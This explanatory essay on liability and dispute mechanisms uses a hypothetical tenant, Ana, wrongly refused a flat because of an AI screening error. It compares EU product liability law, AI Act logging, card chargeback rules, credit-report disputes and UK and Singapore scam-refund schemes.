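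Countries are drafting different rules on evidence, although they are supposed to adopt the same ones. Denmark's draft would let courts order a defendant to compile new documents from information it holds. Finland's would let courts order only how a defendant presents existing evidence, and would rule out fines for refusing, according to Inside Privacy. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden also use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" test, which could make the presumption easier to trigger. The EU Court of Justice may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

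### Why a refused tenancy is not covered

Ana could not recover her extra rent under these rules, because the Directive covers only three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Its preamble excludes claims based only on pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination.

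The three firms could therefore owe Ana $2,400 for burnt furniture and nothing for $2,400 in fees and rent, even if the same software fault caused both.

Ana could try to fit her case into one of the three categories. If the refusal led to a depressive illness, the Directive could cover her treatment and lost earnings, but not her extra rent, which would result from the refusal rather than the illness. She might argue that the integrator corrupted her data by adding someone else's eviction, but that argument is weak because the integrator uses the file for business. The Directive also does not treat information as a product, and her complaint is largely about false information in a report.

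The Directive leaves other routes to compensation open. In the EU, Ana's best one is probably the GDPR, which requires firms to keep personal data accurate and to be able to show that they do. She would have to prove the infringement, her loss and the link between them, but the integrator would have to prove that it was not responsible.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with claims that the Product Liability Directive excludes. It would have covered fault-based compensation claims for any kind of damage that national law recognised. Before suing, people could have asked a court to order a firm to hand over evidence about a high-risk AI system if the firm had refused to provide it. If the firm ignored the order, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care.

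Under the proposal, a court would also have presumed that a firm's fault caused the AI's output once the claimant had proved that the firm was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. Ana would still have had to identify a firm at fault, but being able to obtain evidence first would have made this easier.

The proposal would not have guaranteed her compensation either, because it did not change national rules on damage. German tort law, for example, generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness. Her position would have been better in France, where such losses are easier to recover.

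The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. The argument has since resumed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the amendment to the AI Act, replied that the Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act gives Ana no right to compensation.

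### Keeping the logs

Disclosure rules achieve little if the firm has deleted its records. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, which may not include Ana's screening report.

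Keeping logs for only six months is too short for her. Her loss reaches $2,400 only after nine months in the more expensive flat. If she waited until then to claim, both firms could lawfully have deleted their logs three months earlier. By comparison, the Product Liability Directive gives injured people three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the firm responsible.

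The Act also requires a provider to give its logs to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, but Ana would have to ask for her personal data under the GDPR or get a court to order disclosure.

Missing logs can still affect a claim for compensation, because a court applying the Product Liability Directive should presume that a product was defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) describes the same effect for breaches of the AI Act's mandatory safety requirements more generally. The presumption only helps people whose damage the Directive covers, so Ana would need a similar rule in the law that governs her claim.

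A useful log for Ana's case would be quite small. The integrator would keep the court document, what the model extracted from it, the model version, the details it compared with her application, and the result it sent to the manager. The manager would record its cut-off and its reason for refusing her. The firms could then tell whether the model had misread the document or the integrator had matched it to the wrong person.

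The integrator should store the model's answer as soon as it arrives, because the developer may not record individual requests, or may delete the records within weeks. Keeping everyone's records for three years would create a privacy risk. A firm could reduce this risk by keeping the full file only for refused applicants and deleting the rest after a few months.

### Testing the system before suing

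Logs show what the system did with Ana's application, but not what it would have done with a different one. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes that people should be able to find this out themselves without starting a lawsuit. They would choose which facts to change, which they cannot do with the explanations that firms already owe under the GDPR.

The procedure would work as follows:

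1. After a refusal in which an algorithm played a material part, the person has 30 days to ask for access.
2. She can submit up to 50 altered versions of her application to a test copy of the system, which must be the version that made the decision.
3. For each one she sees the score, its margin of uncertainty and her ranking, but not the model's internal workings.
4. If a change that shouldn't matter makes a large enough difference, she has grounds for an appeal, and the firm has to justify the result.

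In an invented example, Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. Changing only her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. The employer would then have to explain why the date matters. Most people wouldn't know what to test, so the firm would also run a standard set of 10 to 15 tests on request and send a plain-language report.

Ana could resubmit her application without the eviction. If her score rose from 41 to 78 and the manager's cut-off was 60, she would have good evidence that the false entry had put her below it. The test wouldn't show whether the manager relied on the score or which firm made the error. She has simpler evidence in the court record. Testing would be more useful to someone like Mobley, whose complaint is about how software treats older applicants rather than about a false fact.

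Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, brought between 2012 and 2025. In the cases that had ended, people who obtained some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), while those without such evidence succeeded in 1 of 11.

These figures probably reflect which cases lawyers choose to pursue more than the effect of evidence. Stewart acknowledges this and notes that people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain disclosure. A single researcher classified all the cases, and the paper's tables give both 11 and 13 as the number of people without evidence who had reached a result. The figures are consistent with the idea that people need evidence to win, but they can't show how many more would win if everyone had it.

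The proposal has a problem when the firms are separate. Developers regularly retire old models, so an integrator may be unable to rerun the version that scored Ana. Stewart would have the presumption favour the applicant if the firm had not kept that version. This is fair to Ana, but the integrator might lose because of the developer's decision. The integrator's contract should therefore require the developer to keep retired versions available for testing, or to cover the resulting cost if it doesn't.

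AI models can also give the same application slightly different scores on different runs. Stewart suggests, based on informal testing, that ordinary variation is around 2 to 5 percentile points, and proposes that a shift of more than 15 points should normally count. A regulator would need to measure the variation in each product before setting a threshold.

### Trade secrets and false claims

Firms often object that handing over evidence would expose their trade secrets, but in Ana's case this objection is mostly weak. She can use a court record to prove that the report was wrong, and the manager's reasons for refusing her are not a trade secret. The model's design might matter when the integrator and developer argue over whose error it was, but they can do that under their own confidentiality agreement. Not requiring Ana to prove whose error it was therefore also protects the firms' secrets.

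A company's objection to disclosing trade secrets is stronger when someone challenges the scoring method itself. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score in sentencing even though the company kept the weights secret and the defendant couldn't check how the score was calculated. The Product Liability Directive gives courts better options, such as limiting who sees a document, closing part of a hearing or releasing an edited version.

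Testing with altered inputs would reveal even less, because the person sees only results. Stewart calculates that 50 queries would cover under 1% of the possible combinations in a typical system. A group could learn more by pooling its queries, so Stewart suggests limiting each person to ten a month across all applications, which is hard to reconcile with 50 for a single decision. For fraud-detection systems, where the risk of abuse is greater, an approved representative would run the tests instead.

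Firms might also face false denials from people who really were evicted, but most would fail quickly because the integrator would find a court record with the person's date of birth on it. Requiring a signed statement, with a penalty for lying, would discourage some of the rest. Some dishonest claims would still succeed against firms that had lost their records, but firms can avoid this by keeping their records.

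The cost of handling more complaints looks manageable. Stewart puts the cost of a US credit-report dispute at $5 to $10. If 12% of refused applicants complained, as Medicare Advantage patients do, and each complaint cost $10, the average cost would be $1.20 per refusal. Checking a court record by hand may well cost more, but even at $50 per complaint the average would be $6.

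## Passing a complaint from one firm to the next

A property manager can compare a court record with Ana's application, but it can't correct the integrator's file or find out whether the developer's model misread the court papers. Someone has to pass her complaint to those firms, which have never dealt with her. Card networks do this routinely, and Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025. American credit bureaus also pass complaints to the firms that supplied the data, but often without much of what the person said.

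### A $200 desk that never arrives

Ana orders a $200 desk online and pays with a Visa credit card. The shop promises delivery by 16 March. The desk doesn't arrive, the shop stops answering her emails, and on 25 March she complains to the bank that issued her card.

The issuer can only pass on complaints that fit a list. The April 2024 edition of Visa's rulebook has four numbered categories: fraud, authorisation, processing errors and consumer disputes. Each covers several specific complaints, and each complaint has its own number (usually called a reason code), time limits, paperwork and permitted replies. Ana's code is 13.1, for goods or services that the customer did not receive. If the shop had charged her twice, the code would be 12.6.

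To use code 13.1, the issuer must describe the purchase and certify that the desk did not arrive on time and that Ana tried to settle the matter with the shop. The issuer can't use this code if she is unhappy with the desk's quality, cancelled before the delivery date, or is waiting for customs in her own country to release it. If only a $60 drawer unit were missing, the claim would be for $60.

The issuer has 120 days from the promised delivery date, until 14 July, to act. It credits Ana's account with the $200 and files the chargeback on 1 April. If every firm then takes as long as it can, the dispute runs like this:

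| Date | What happens | Who holds the $200 afterwards | Who loses if the firm does nothing | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | The issuer files the chargeback | Issuer | Issuer, once its time to file runs out | The shop pays its payment processor's dispute fee |
| 1 May | The acquirer sends the shop's evidence | Acquirer | Shop | The processor may charge for the response |
| 31 May | The issuer contests the evidence | Acquirer | Issuer | The processor may charge the shop for the extra round |
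| 30 June | The acquirer gives in or refuses | Issuer if the acquirer gives in, otherwise the acquirer | Shop | The same |
| 10 July | The issuer asks Visa to rule | Acquirer, until the ruling | Issuer | The loser pays $600 |

The acquirer usually takes the $200 from the shop when the chargeback arrives. Whether the shop gets the money back during the later rounds depends on its contract. The $600 figure comes from *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)* (2025, updated in October 2026) by Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants. The playbook gives the same time limits as the 2024 rulebook.

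### The shop's evidence and the second round

The shop can win by proving that Ana, or someone she authorised, received the desk at the agreed address. It can also show that it has already refunded her, or that she no longer disputes the payment. Visa tells merchants that did not deliver to accept the dispute.

The shop has less than 30 days to find its evidence because its payment processor keeps part of that time. Adyen, a large processor, gives merchants nine days for Visa disputes over locally processed payments in the US and Canada, and 18 days elsewhere. Visa also charges US and Canadian merchants more if they are slow to accept or answer a dispute, according to *Visa Rule Changes* by Chargebacks911, which sells dispute services too.

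Suppose the shop sends a courier's photograph of a parcel on a doorstep. To reply, the issuer normally needs new information, such as a photograph showing that Ana's front door is a different colour, and can't just repeat her complaint. It can also change the reason code at this point if the original claim was valid. This second round, called pre-arbitration, gives the acquirer a last chance to return the money before Visa decides the case.

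### The network's ruling

Visa decides the case on the rules that applied when Ana bought the desk, though it may also consider fairness. Neither bank can show Visa a document that it has not already shown the other. Visa can make one bank pay or divide the loss between them. Its decision on a $200 purchase is final, because an appeal requires new evidence and a disputed amount of at least $5,000.

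The fee discourages both banks from going this far. A bank that gives in loses $200, while one that goes to a ruling and loses pays $800. Going to a ruling is therefore worth the risk only if the bank has more than a 75% chance of winning ($600 ÷ $800). Two banks looking at the same evidence can't both be right to think their chances are that good, so one of them should normally give in. On a $5,000 purchase, the threshold falls to about 11% ($600 ÷ $5,600).

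Some merchants can't get a ruling at all. Chargeflow notes that Stripe, a payment processor popular with small online shops, does not support arbitration.

Ana doesn't have to wait for the banks to settle their dispute. Under the federal billing rules, her issuer must decide her complaint by 31 May, but the banks can go on arguing into July. She takes no part in the arbitration between them. If her issuer finds in her favour and later loses the arbitration, it can't take the credit back from her.

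### Mastercard and fraud claims

Mastercard's procedure is similar, but it also puts most new chargebacks on hold briefly while the acquirer asks the merchant whether it wants to settle, according to Mastercard's *Dispute Resolution Cycle*. The merchant's side then has 45 days to send evidence, and the issuer has 45 days to contest it. The loser of a ruling pays $500 in fees, according to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Process*.

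Under the procedure in Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023), the effect of not responding depends on the stage of the dispute. An acquirer that does not answer a pre-arbitration claim within 30 days loses, and Mastercard moves the money automatically. If an acquirer does not answer a later arbitration case within ten days, Mastercard treats this as a refusal and rules on the evidence it has.

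If Ana says that she never bought the desk, the Visa process is shorter, because the acquirer can't make the ordinary reply to a fraud claim and has to go straight to pre-arbitration. The $200 stays with the issuer unless the issuer accepts the shop's evidence or Visa decides in the shop's favor. The networks' rules on chip cards and online identity checks often already determine which side bears a fraud loss.

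### Why card disputes keep moving

The disputed money moves between the firms along with the claim. Once the issuer files, the shop is $200 short and has a reason to look for its delivery records. When the shop sends good evidence, the issuer is short instead and has to decide whether Ana's complaint is worth pursuing. One of them always has a reason to act next, which is rarely the case when a customer emails a support desk.

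A firm also loses if it ignores a claim. Under Visa's rules, a bank that misses a deadline loses the case, and if it doesn't pay, Visa moves the money itself.

Fixed categories save time because a clerk at the acquirer can see from "13.1" what evidence to ask the shop for. A fixed list will always miss some problems, so both networks have a separate procedure, called compliance, for losses that no reason code covers. A bank using it must show that the other side broke a network rule and that this caused its loss.

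All of this depends on both banks having agreed to Visa's rules. Visa can also check some facts itself. Outside Europe, if the banks' records differ on whether the issuer approved a payment, Visa's own record prevails.

Disputes are also rare. Visa processed 281.3 billion payments in the year to September 2026, so customers dispute fewer than one in 2,000. Refused applicants would probably complain far more often, so each complaint would need to be cheap to handle.

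### Disputes over purchases the customer made

Merchants object that this system is too generous to customers. Some customers dispute genuine purchases because they forgot a subscription, didn't recognise the shop's name on a statement, had a child who used the card, or wanted to avoid paying. Merchants call all of these cases, including the honest mistakes, "friendly fraud", and Visa calls them first-party misuse.

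The shop loses the payment before anyone looks at its evidence, and it may pay a dispute fee even if it wins. On a small sale, defending the claim can cost more than giving in. Card issuers also have a commercial reason to believe their customers, because a cardholder who feels badly treated can switch banks.

Nobody knows how common false disputes are, because a bank can't know for certain who clicked "buy" and an uncontested claim isn't necessarily true. A widely repeated estimate, usually attributed to Visa, is that they make up as much as 75% of all chargebacks. Visa sells dispute tools to merchants, and the companies that repeat the estimate often sell protection against such claims. Surveys of merchants can't settle the question either, but they are useful on cost. *Chargebacks* (Apgar, 2026), a report that Mastercard sponsored, gives merchants' own figures for what a chargeback costs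 them and how hard they find the process.

Visa disputes became rarer as a share of payments between 2019 and 2025. The total number of disputes rose 35%, while the number of payments roughly doubled from about 138 billion in Visa's 2019 financial year. False disputes could still have become more common while other kinds declined, but the total doesn't show whether they did.

The rules are meant to limit abuse without making every customer prove her honesty. If Ana claims that the same shop failed to deliver three or more purchases within 30 days, her issuer must get a signed letter from her. The issuer must also review each claim before filing it. "Compelling evidence" rules let online merchants defeat some false fraud claims with records of the customer's earlier purchases.

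A tenancy scheme would have the opposite problem, because a property manager reviewing its own refusal is more likely to dismiss true complaints than to accept false ones.

### Credit report disputes

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion run the national credit bureaus in the United States. Lenders send them data about borrowers and buy reports on applicants from them. A borrower who finds a mistake can complain to the bureau, which must pass the complaint to the lender within five business days. Like a tenant-screening company, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate.

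Suppose Ana's credit report lists a $3,000 loan she never took out. She sends the bureau a two-page letter and a copy of her passport. The bureau picks a standard code, such as one meaning "not mine", and may add a line of text. It sends these to the lender through e-OSCAR, a system the bureaus share. The lender compares the disputed entry with its own records and replies that the entry is correct, needs changing or should be deleted.

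This comparison is the weak point. If the lender attached the loan to the wrong person, its own records will contain the same mistake, and a quick check will wrongly confirm that the loan is theirs. The CFPB reported in December 2012 that the bureaus passed about 85% of disputed items to the companies that had supplied them, and might not include the documents people had mailed in. The bureaus have since made it possible to attach documents, but regulators have continued to find them ignoring evidence.

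### How many credit reports contain errors

The Federal Trade Commission published the most careful study of these errors, a report to Congress dated December 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 people go through their reports from all three bureaus, 2,968 reports in total, and helped those who found possible errors to dispute them. Of the 1,001:

- 262 (26%) found a possible error that could affect their credit score
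- 206 (21%) had at least one report changed after a dispute
- 129 (13%) had a change in their credit score
- 52 (5%) moved into a better risk category, which could have meant a cheaper car loan

A changed report doesn't prove that the entry was wrong, because a bureau must also delete anything it can't verify. Some errors will also have survived a dispute. In a follow-up published in 2015, the Commission questioned 121 participants who had at least one unresolved dispute. Of these, 84 still believed that something on their report was wrong, and about half of the 84 planned to give up. The participants had expert help, so ordinary borrowers probably do worse.

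More recent official findings are mainly about how the bureaus handle complaints. In January 2022, the CFPB reported on complaints that people had sent to the bureaus through its website. The bureaus reported giving relief in fewer than 2% of them in 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. One reason was that they often didn't respond in substance when they suspected that someone else, such as a credit-repair company, had sent the complaint. Such companies do dispute large numbers of accurate debts, which is the credit bureaus' version of friendly fraud. The 2% figure therefore reflects the bureaus' willingness to investigate more than the number of reports that were wrong.

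In January 2025, the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty after finding that it had ignored documents people sent in and had let deleted errors back onto their reports. The same month, the CFPB sued Experian, alleging that the company failed to pass on all the relevant information and accepted lenders' answers uncritically. Experian denied the allegations.

The case closest to Ana's involved TransUnion's tenant-screening business. In October 2023, the company agreed to pay $15 million to settle claims by the FTC and the CFPB that it had failed to keep eviction records accurate. The agencies alleged that it had reported sealed cases, listed the same case more than once and withheld the names of the firms that supplied its records.

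### Why a deadline was not enough

Credit report disputes already have several of the features that make card disputes work. The bureaus share a system, use fixed codes and work to a deadline. If the lender never answers, the bureau must delete the disputed entry.

But a lender can easily avoid this outcome by replying that its records match. It loses no money while the dispute is open, and it can keep the entry without sending Ana's bureau a signed contract. A shop that told its acquirer only that its records showed a delivery would probably lose the dispute.

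There is also no equivalent of Visa's ruling. If the bureau sides with the lender, Ana can add a short statement to her file, complain to a regulator or sue. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a bureau may have to look beyond what the lender tells it, but borrowers can enforce that duty only in court.

Credit bureaus also have less financial incentive than card issuers to resolve complaints. Lenders pay for the bureaus' reports, and borrowers can't take their files elsewhere, whereas a card issuer earns money from the customer who is complaining.

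### Ana's complaint on both routes

Of Ana's $2,400, only the $150 in application fees could go through the real card system, and only if she paid them by card. The property manager did process her application, and code 13.1 excludes complaints about the quality of a service, so she would probably need to win the dispute under another code.

If a tenancy system copied the card rules, the manager would credit Ana with $2,400 and claim it from the integrator. The integrator would have 30 days to produce a court record with her date of birth on it. An integrator that couldn't do so could pass the claim on to the developer if the developer's model had misread the court papers. With a $600 ruling fee, a firm would need only a 20% chance of winning to risk a ruling ($600 ÷ ($2,400 + $600)), so these cases would need rulings more often than disputes over $200 desks.

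The credit-report route exists already. Ana writes to the integrator, which codes her complaint and checks the eviction with its source. Today, both routes would stall:

| Stage | Card-style claim | Credit-style dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Ana to the property manager | Nothing obliges the manager to credit her or open a claim | The manager can tell her to contact the integrator |
| Property manager to integrator | The manager has no right to take the money back, and they have no agreed codes | The 30-day limit starts when Ana complains, not normally when the manager does |
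| Integrator to developer | The developer's terms may disclaim responsibility | The developer supplied no data about Ana, so the integrator has no duty to tell it |
| Final decision | The firms have not agreed on anyone to rule | Ana can add a statement to her file or sue |

The card-style claim stops almost immediately because the manager hasn't paid Ana anything, so it has no loss to pass on and no reason to write to the integrator. A sympathetic manager might send an email anyway, but the integrator would owe the manager only what their contract promised.

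Ana's own dispute would get further, because the integrator must investigate it. If the integrator looked up the court record and compared dates of birth, it would delete the eviction. If it checked only that a case existed under her name, or asked the data company that sold it the record, it could wrongly confirm the eviction. Running the court papers through the same model again might repeat the misreading.

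Even if Ana's dispute succeeds, the people who need to know might not find out. After a deletion, she can ask the integrator to notify anyone who received the report for a tenancy decision in the past six months, but this isn't automatic, and someone else may already have rented the flat. The developer would probably not be told, so its model could misread the next tenant's papers in the same way.

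### Reason codes for refused tenancies

The credit bureaus' experience shows that a code can do harm if it replaces the complaint. A tenancy scheme should use codes to decide where a complaint goes first, and send Ana's letter and documents with it. Four codes would cover most cases:

| What the applicant reports | Who answers first | What it must check |
|---|---|---|
| The eviction is someone else's | Integrator | The date of birth or another identifier in the court record |
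| The case was sealed, dismissed or listed twice | Integrator | The court's current record |
| The manager broke its own rule | Property manager | The written cut-off and the reason it recorded |
| Something else | Property manager | The whole complaint, read by a person |

The codes describe what Ana can see for herself, so they don't show which firm made the error. The integrator should check its logs and add a second code identifying that firm. If the model was at fault, the integrator should also send the developer the court document and the model's answer, after removing details the developer doesn't need, such as Ana's address.

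The developer could then search for the same misreading in other documents, which it couldn't do with a code meaning only "not mine".

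## Dividing the loss between firms

Often more than one firm contributes to an error. Suppose the logs in Ana's case show three failures. The developer's model left out the evicted tenant's date of birth when it read the court papers. The integrator then matched the eviction to Ana by name alone. The property manager had a policy of phoning applicants before refusing them over an eviction, but skipped the call. A judge assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the integrator and 30% to the property manager.

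### Ana's $2,400 under five rules

Lawmakers and card networks use five main rules to divide losses like this one. If all three firms can pay, Ana receives her $2,400 under every rule, and only the firms' shares differ. If the integrator has gone bankrupt, the choice of rule also affects Ana.

| Rule | Developer bears | Integrator bears | Property manager bears | Ana receives if the integrator is bankrupt |
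|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between integrator and manager | $0 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $2,400, all from the manager |
| Ordered list, with the integrator first | $0 | $2,400 | $0 | $0, unless the rule moves on to the next firm |
| Liability shift to the firm that skipped a required check, here the integrator | $0 | $2,400 | $0 | $2,400, all from the manager |
| Joint and several liability | $480 | $1,200 | $720 | $2,400: $960 from the developer, $1,440 from the manager |
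| Proportionate liability | $480 | $1,200 | $720 | $1,200 |

For the equal split and the liability shift, the table assumes that the manager pays Ana first, as a customer's own bank often does in the payment systems that use these rules. The judge's percentages matter only under joint and several liability and proportionate liability, so the other rules avoid the cost of working them out.

### An equal split for bank-transfer scams

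In the UK, a thief might phone Ana, pretend to be from her bank and persuade her to transfer £1,000 to an account at another bank. This is called authorised push payment fraud. The law on unauthorised payments doesn't cover it, because Ana authorised the payment herself.

Since 7 October 2024, Ana's bank has generally had to refund her, and the bank that held the thief's account has had to pay half of the cost. The procedure has three steps:

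1. Ana reports the scam, and her bank notifies the receiving bank within two hours.
2. Her bank refunds the £1,000 within five business days. It can pause the clock while it waits for information, but must close the claim within 35 business days.
3. The receiving bank pays Ana's bank £500 within five business days of the request.

Ana's bank can deduct up to £100 from each claim and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000. It can refuse a refund if she was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a clear warning, but not if a vulnerability made it harder for her to protect herself. The rule doesn't cover transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or ordinary disputes with sellers.

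In *Practical insights for consumers and firms*, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the rule, gives two reasons for the half share. It says that it is fair for the bank with the fraudster's account to help repay victims, and that the cost encourages that bank to make such accounts harder to keep. Under the voluntary code that many large banks had followed since 2019, the receiving bank generally paid nothing.

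Like the integrator, the receiving bank doesn't deal with the victim but can see something that the firm dealing with her can't. An equal split is quick because nobody has to decide how much each firm could see, but it would charge a property manager $1,200 even if the manager had done everything right.

### What happened to scams and refunds

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the PSR, compared the scheme's first year with April to December 2023. After seasonal adjustment, the value of scam transfers was about 21% lower in the scheme's first year, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks and other payment firms refunded 65% of the money lost, up from 54%. They paid about the same total in refunds, because the higher refund rate applied to a smaller loss.

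They did spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing scams, handling claims and reporting. This range is rough because it comes from 17 firms, many of which had also been fighting fraud for other reasons. Where a firm couldn't say how much of a cost was due to the scheme, Frontier Economics counted 50% of it in the low estimate and 80% in the high one.

Subtracting these costs from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. Two harder-to-measure effects change the result:

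| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams reported within six months | +73 |
| Assumed similar fall in scams that take longer to report | +18 |
| Rise in scam transfers abroad, if the scheme caused all of it | −39 |
| Extra costs for firms | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit | −4 to +8 |

The scheme doesn't cover transfers abroad, so a thief who finds UK accounts harder to use has a reason to ask for an overseas transfer. Nobody knows how much of the £39 million rise came from this. On the other hand, the evaluation may understate the scheme's effect, because it assumes that scams would otherwise have stayed at their 2023 level, and they might have grown.

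The evaluation had no control group, since the scheme applied to every firm at once. Around the same time, the PSR also extended a service that checks whether the name a customer types matches the account, and a change in the law let banks hold suspicious payments for longer. Frontier Economics therefore looked at which firms improved. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut theirs by 23% at most, and some didn't improve at all.

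That pattern fits the idea that liability changed behaviour, because the firms with the worst records had the most to lose. It would also appear if firms with unusually bad figures in 2023 had returned to normal. The interviews give a little support to the first explanation. One firm that had rarely refunded victims called the scheme "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls, which included new software and holds on risky payments. The scheme probably did reduce scams, but the 21% is the total change and may partly reflect other causes.

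Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to these scams rose 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. The trade association UK Finance, which compiled the figures, dates each scam by when the firm closed the claim, so some of the losses may come from investment scams that began before the scheme. It also counts transfers abroad. Even so, the rise is a reason not to assume that the first year's improvement lasted.

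Critics of the scheme worried that customers would become careless or invent claims once they expected a refund. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution and 0.5% because the customer had made up the scam. Some firms suspect there were more such cases but can't prove it. The rule also can't have changed many people's behaviour yet, since only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew it existed.

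### Differences between firms and unsettled disagreements

Firms under the same rule refunded between 21% and 94% of the money their customers lost. Much of the gap reflects differences in record-keeping and in the number of claims the scheme doesn't cover. For claims it does cover, the PSR (2026) reports a rate of 88% over the first 18 months. But firms also use their discretion differently. One refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while others never used that ground. Firms outside the old voluntary code withheld part of the refund in 93% of cases, compared with 53% at firms that had belonged to it.

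Property managers' decisions would vary in the same way if a tenancy rule let each manager judge whether an applicant had been "careful enough" in checking her own file. A rule-maker could avoid this by not allowing carelessness as a defence. Unlike the victim of a scam, Ana did nothing to bring about the loss.

The two banks can also disagree, for example if Ana's bank thinks she deserves a refund and the receiving bank thinks she ignored an obvious warning. According to slides from the PSR (2024), Ana's bank considers the objection, decides for itself and asks for the half share, which the receiving bank must pay. Erceg, Kopra and Freeman note in *APP fraud reimbursement scheme* that there is no formal procedure for settling the disagreement.

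This is good for the victim, who doesn't have to wait for the banks to agree. It is also fairer than it looks, because the bank making the decision pays the other half and so has little reason to be generous with the other bank's money. But a bank that thinks it has been wrongly charged can only argue or pay late. From October 2024 to June 2025, only 67% of receiving firms paid their share within the five-day limit. The PSR says some firms blame practical difficulties, such as payments that arrive with the wrong reference number, so the figure doesn't show how many were refusing to pay.

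Poor communication adds to the work. Large banks use one system for these claims and the payment system's operator runs another, while some smaller firms still rely on email. Firms told Frontier Economics that they had to assign staff to chase contributions. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) sets December 2026 for a formal consultation on changes, and the PSR says the consultation will include proposals to make firms apply the scheme more consistently.

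A tenancy scheme could adopt the step it lacks from card networks, a ruling on disputes between firms. If the property manager had paid Ana and claimed $1,200 from the integrator, either firm could ask for a ruling, and the loser would pay a $600 fee. An integrator with a strong case could then contest the claim. Because a firm would risk $600 to gain $1,200, asking for a ruling would be worthwhile only if its chance of winning were above one in three ($600 ÷ $1,800).

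### Singapore's ordered list

UK banks complain that they pay for scams that begin elsewhere. Data from the 14 largest UK banking groups showed that 69% of scams started on online platforms and accounted for 30% of the losses. Another 12% started with phone calls or texts but accounted for 31% of the losses.

Singapore includes phone companies. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, which the financial and telecoms regulators introduced on 16 December 2024, covers phishing, in which a thief uses a fake message or website to steal a customer's login details and then empties her account. Instead of splitting the loss, it puts the parties in order:

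1. If the bank failed in any of its listed duties, the bank bears the whole loss.
2. If the bank met its duties and the phone company failed in one of its own, the phone company bears the whole loss.
3. If both met their duties, the customer bears it, though she can still complain or sue under other rules.

A bank's duties include blocking high-risk changes for 12 hours after a customer activates a new security token, alerting her to outgoing payments in real time and letting her freeze her account at any hour. A phone company must block texts that use a registered sender's name without permission and filter out known malicious links. Banks are first in line to bear a loss because they look after the customer's money.

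An investigator only has to answer a series of yes-or-no questions, which is much easier than deciding whether a firm was 40% or 50% at fault. For a tenancy, the integrator might come first, with a duty to match any eviction record on two identifiers. The developer might come second, with a duty to warn integrators about known misreadings, and the manager third, with a duty to check the court record. In Ana's case the integrator failed in its duty, so it would owe the whole $2,400.

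The weakness is the last step, where Ana would get nothing if all three firms had completed their checks and the eviction still ended up on her file. A list of duties can also go out of date as technology changes. And a firm lower down the list, however badly it behaved, pays nothing whenever a firm above it has failed. A rule-maker could remove the worst of these problems by making the integrator, instead of the applicant, bear any loss left at the end.

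### Online platforms in the EU's payment rules

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would extend liability for fraud to online platforms. Under the provisional agreement that negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached on 27 November 2025, a payment firm would have to refund a customer tricked by a fraudster posing as that firm. If a platform knew about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it, the platform would have to compensate the payment firm.

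Both institutions had to adopt the agreed text formally before it could become law. Firms then have a transition period of well over a year, so a victim can't rely on these rules yet.

The platform is liable to the payment firm, not the victim, and its liability depends on what it has been told. The same rule could suit AI developers, which usually know nothing about individual applicants. Suppose the integrator reports in March that the model is dropping dates of birth from one county's court papers, and the developer does nothing. In May the same fault costs another applicant $2,400. The developer would owe the firm that compensated her, but nothing for Ana's refusal in February, before the report. This would give developers a good reason to act on reports, but it could also give them a reason to make reporting difficult. The integrator's contract would need to name an address where a report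 counts as received.

### Liability shifts for chip cards and online payments

Card networks often decide who bears a fraud loss by looking at who failed to use a safer technology. Suppose a thief copies the magnetic stripe on Ana's card onto a fake card and uses it in a shop to buy a $300 television. Before October 2015, her issuer in the US normally bore the loss. The networks then changed the rule for counterfeit cards:

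| | Ana's card has a chip | Ana's card has no chip |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's terminal reads chips | Issuer bears the $300 | Issuer bears the $300 |
| The terminal reads only stripes | The shop's acquirer bears it, and usually charges the shop | Issuer bears the $300 |

A shop that installed a chip terminal was therefore safe from this kind of loss, and nobody had to investigate whether its staff had been careless.

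Online payments have a similar rule. A shop can use 3-D Secure, which asks the card issuer to confirm the customer's identity, for example with a code or a fingerprint. If the issuer confirms it and the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer usually bears the loss instead of the shop. In the EU, if the shop or its payment provider doesn't accept strong authentication, it has to compensate the customer's bank.

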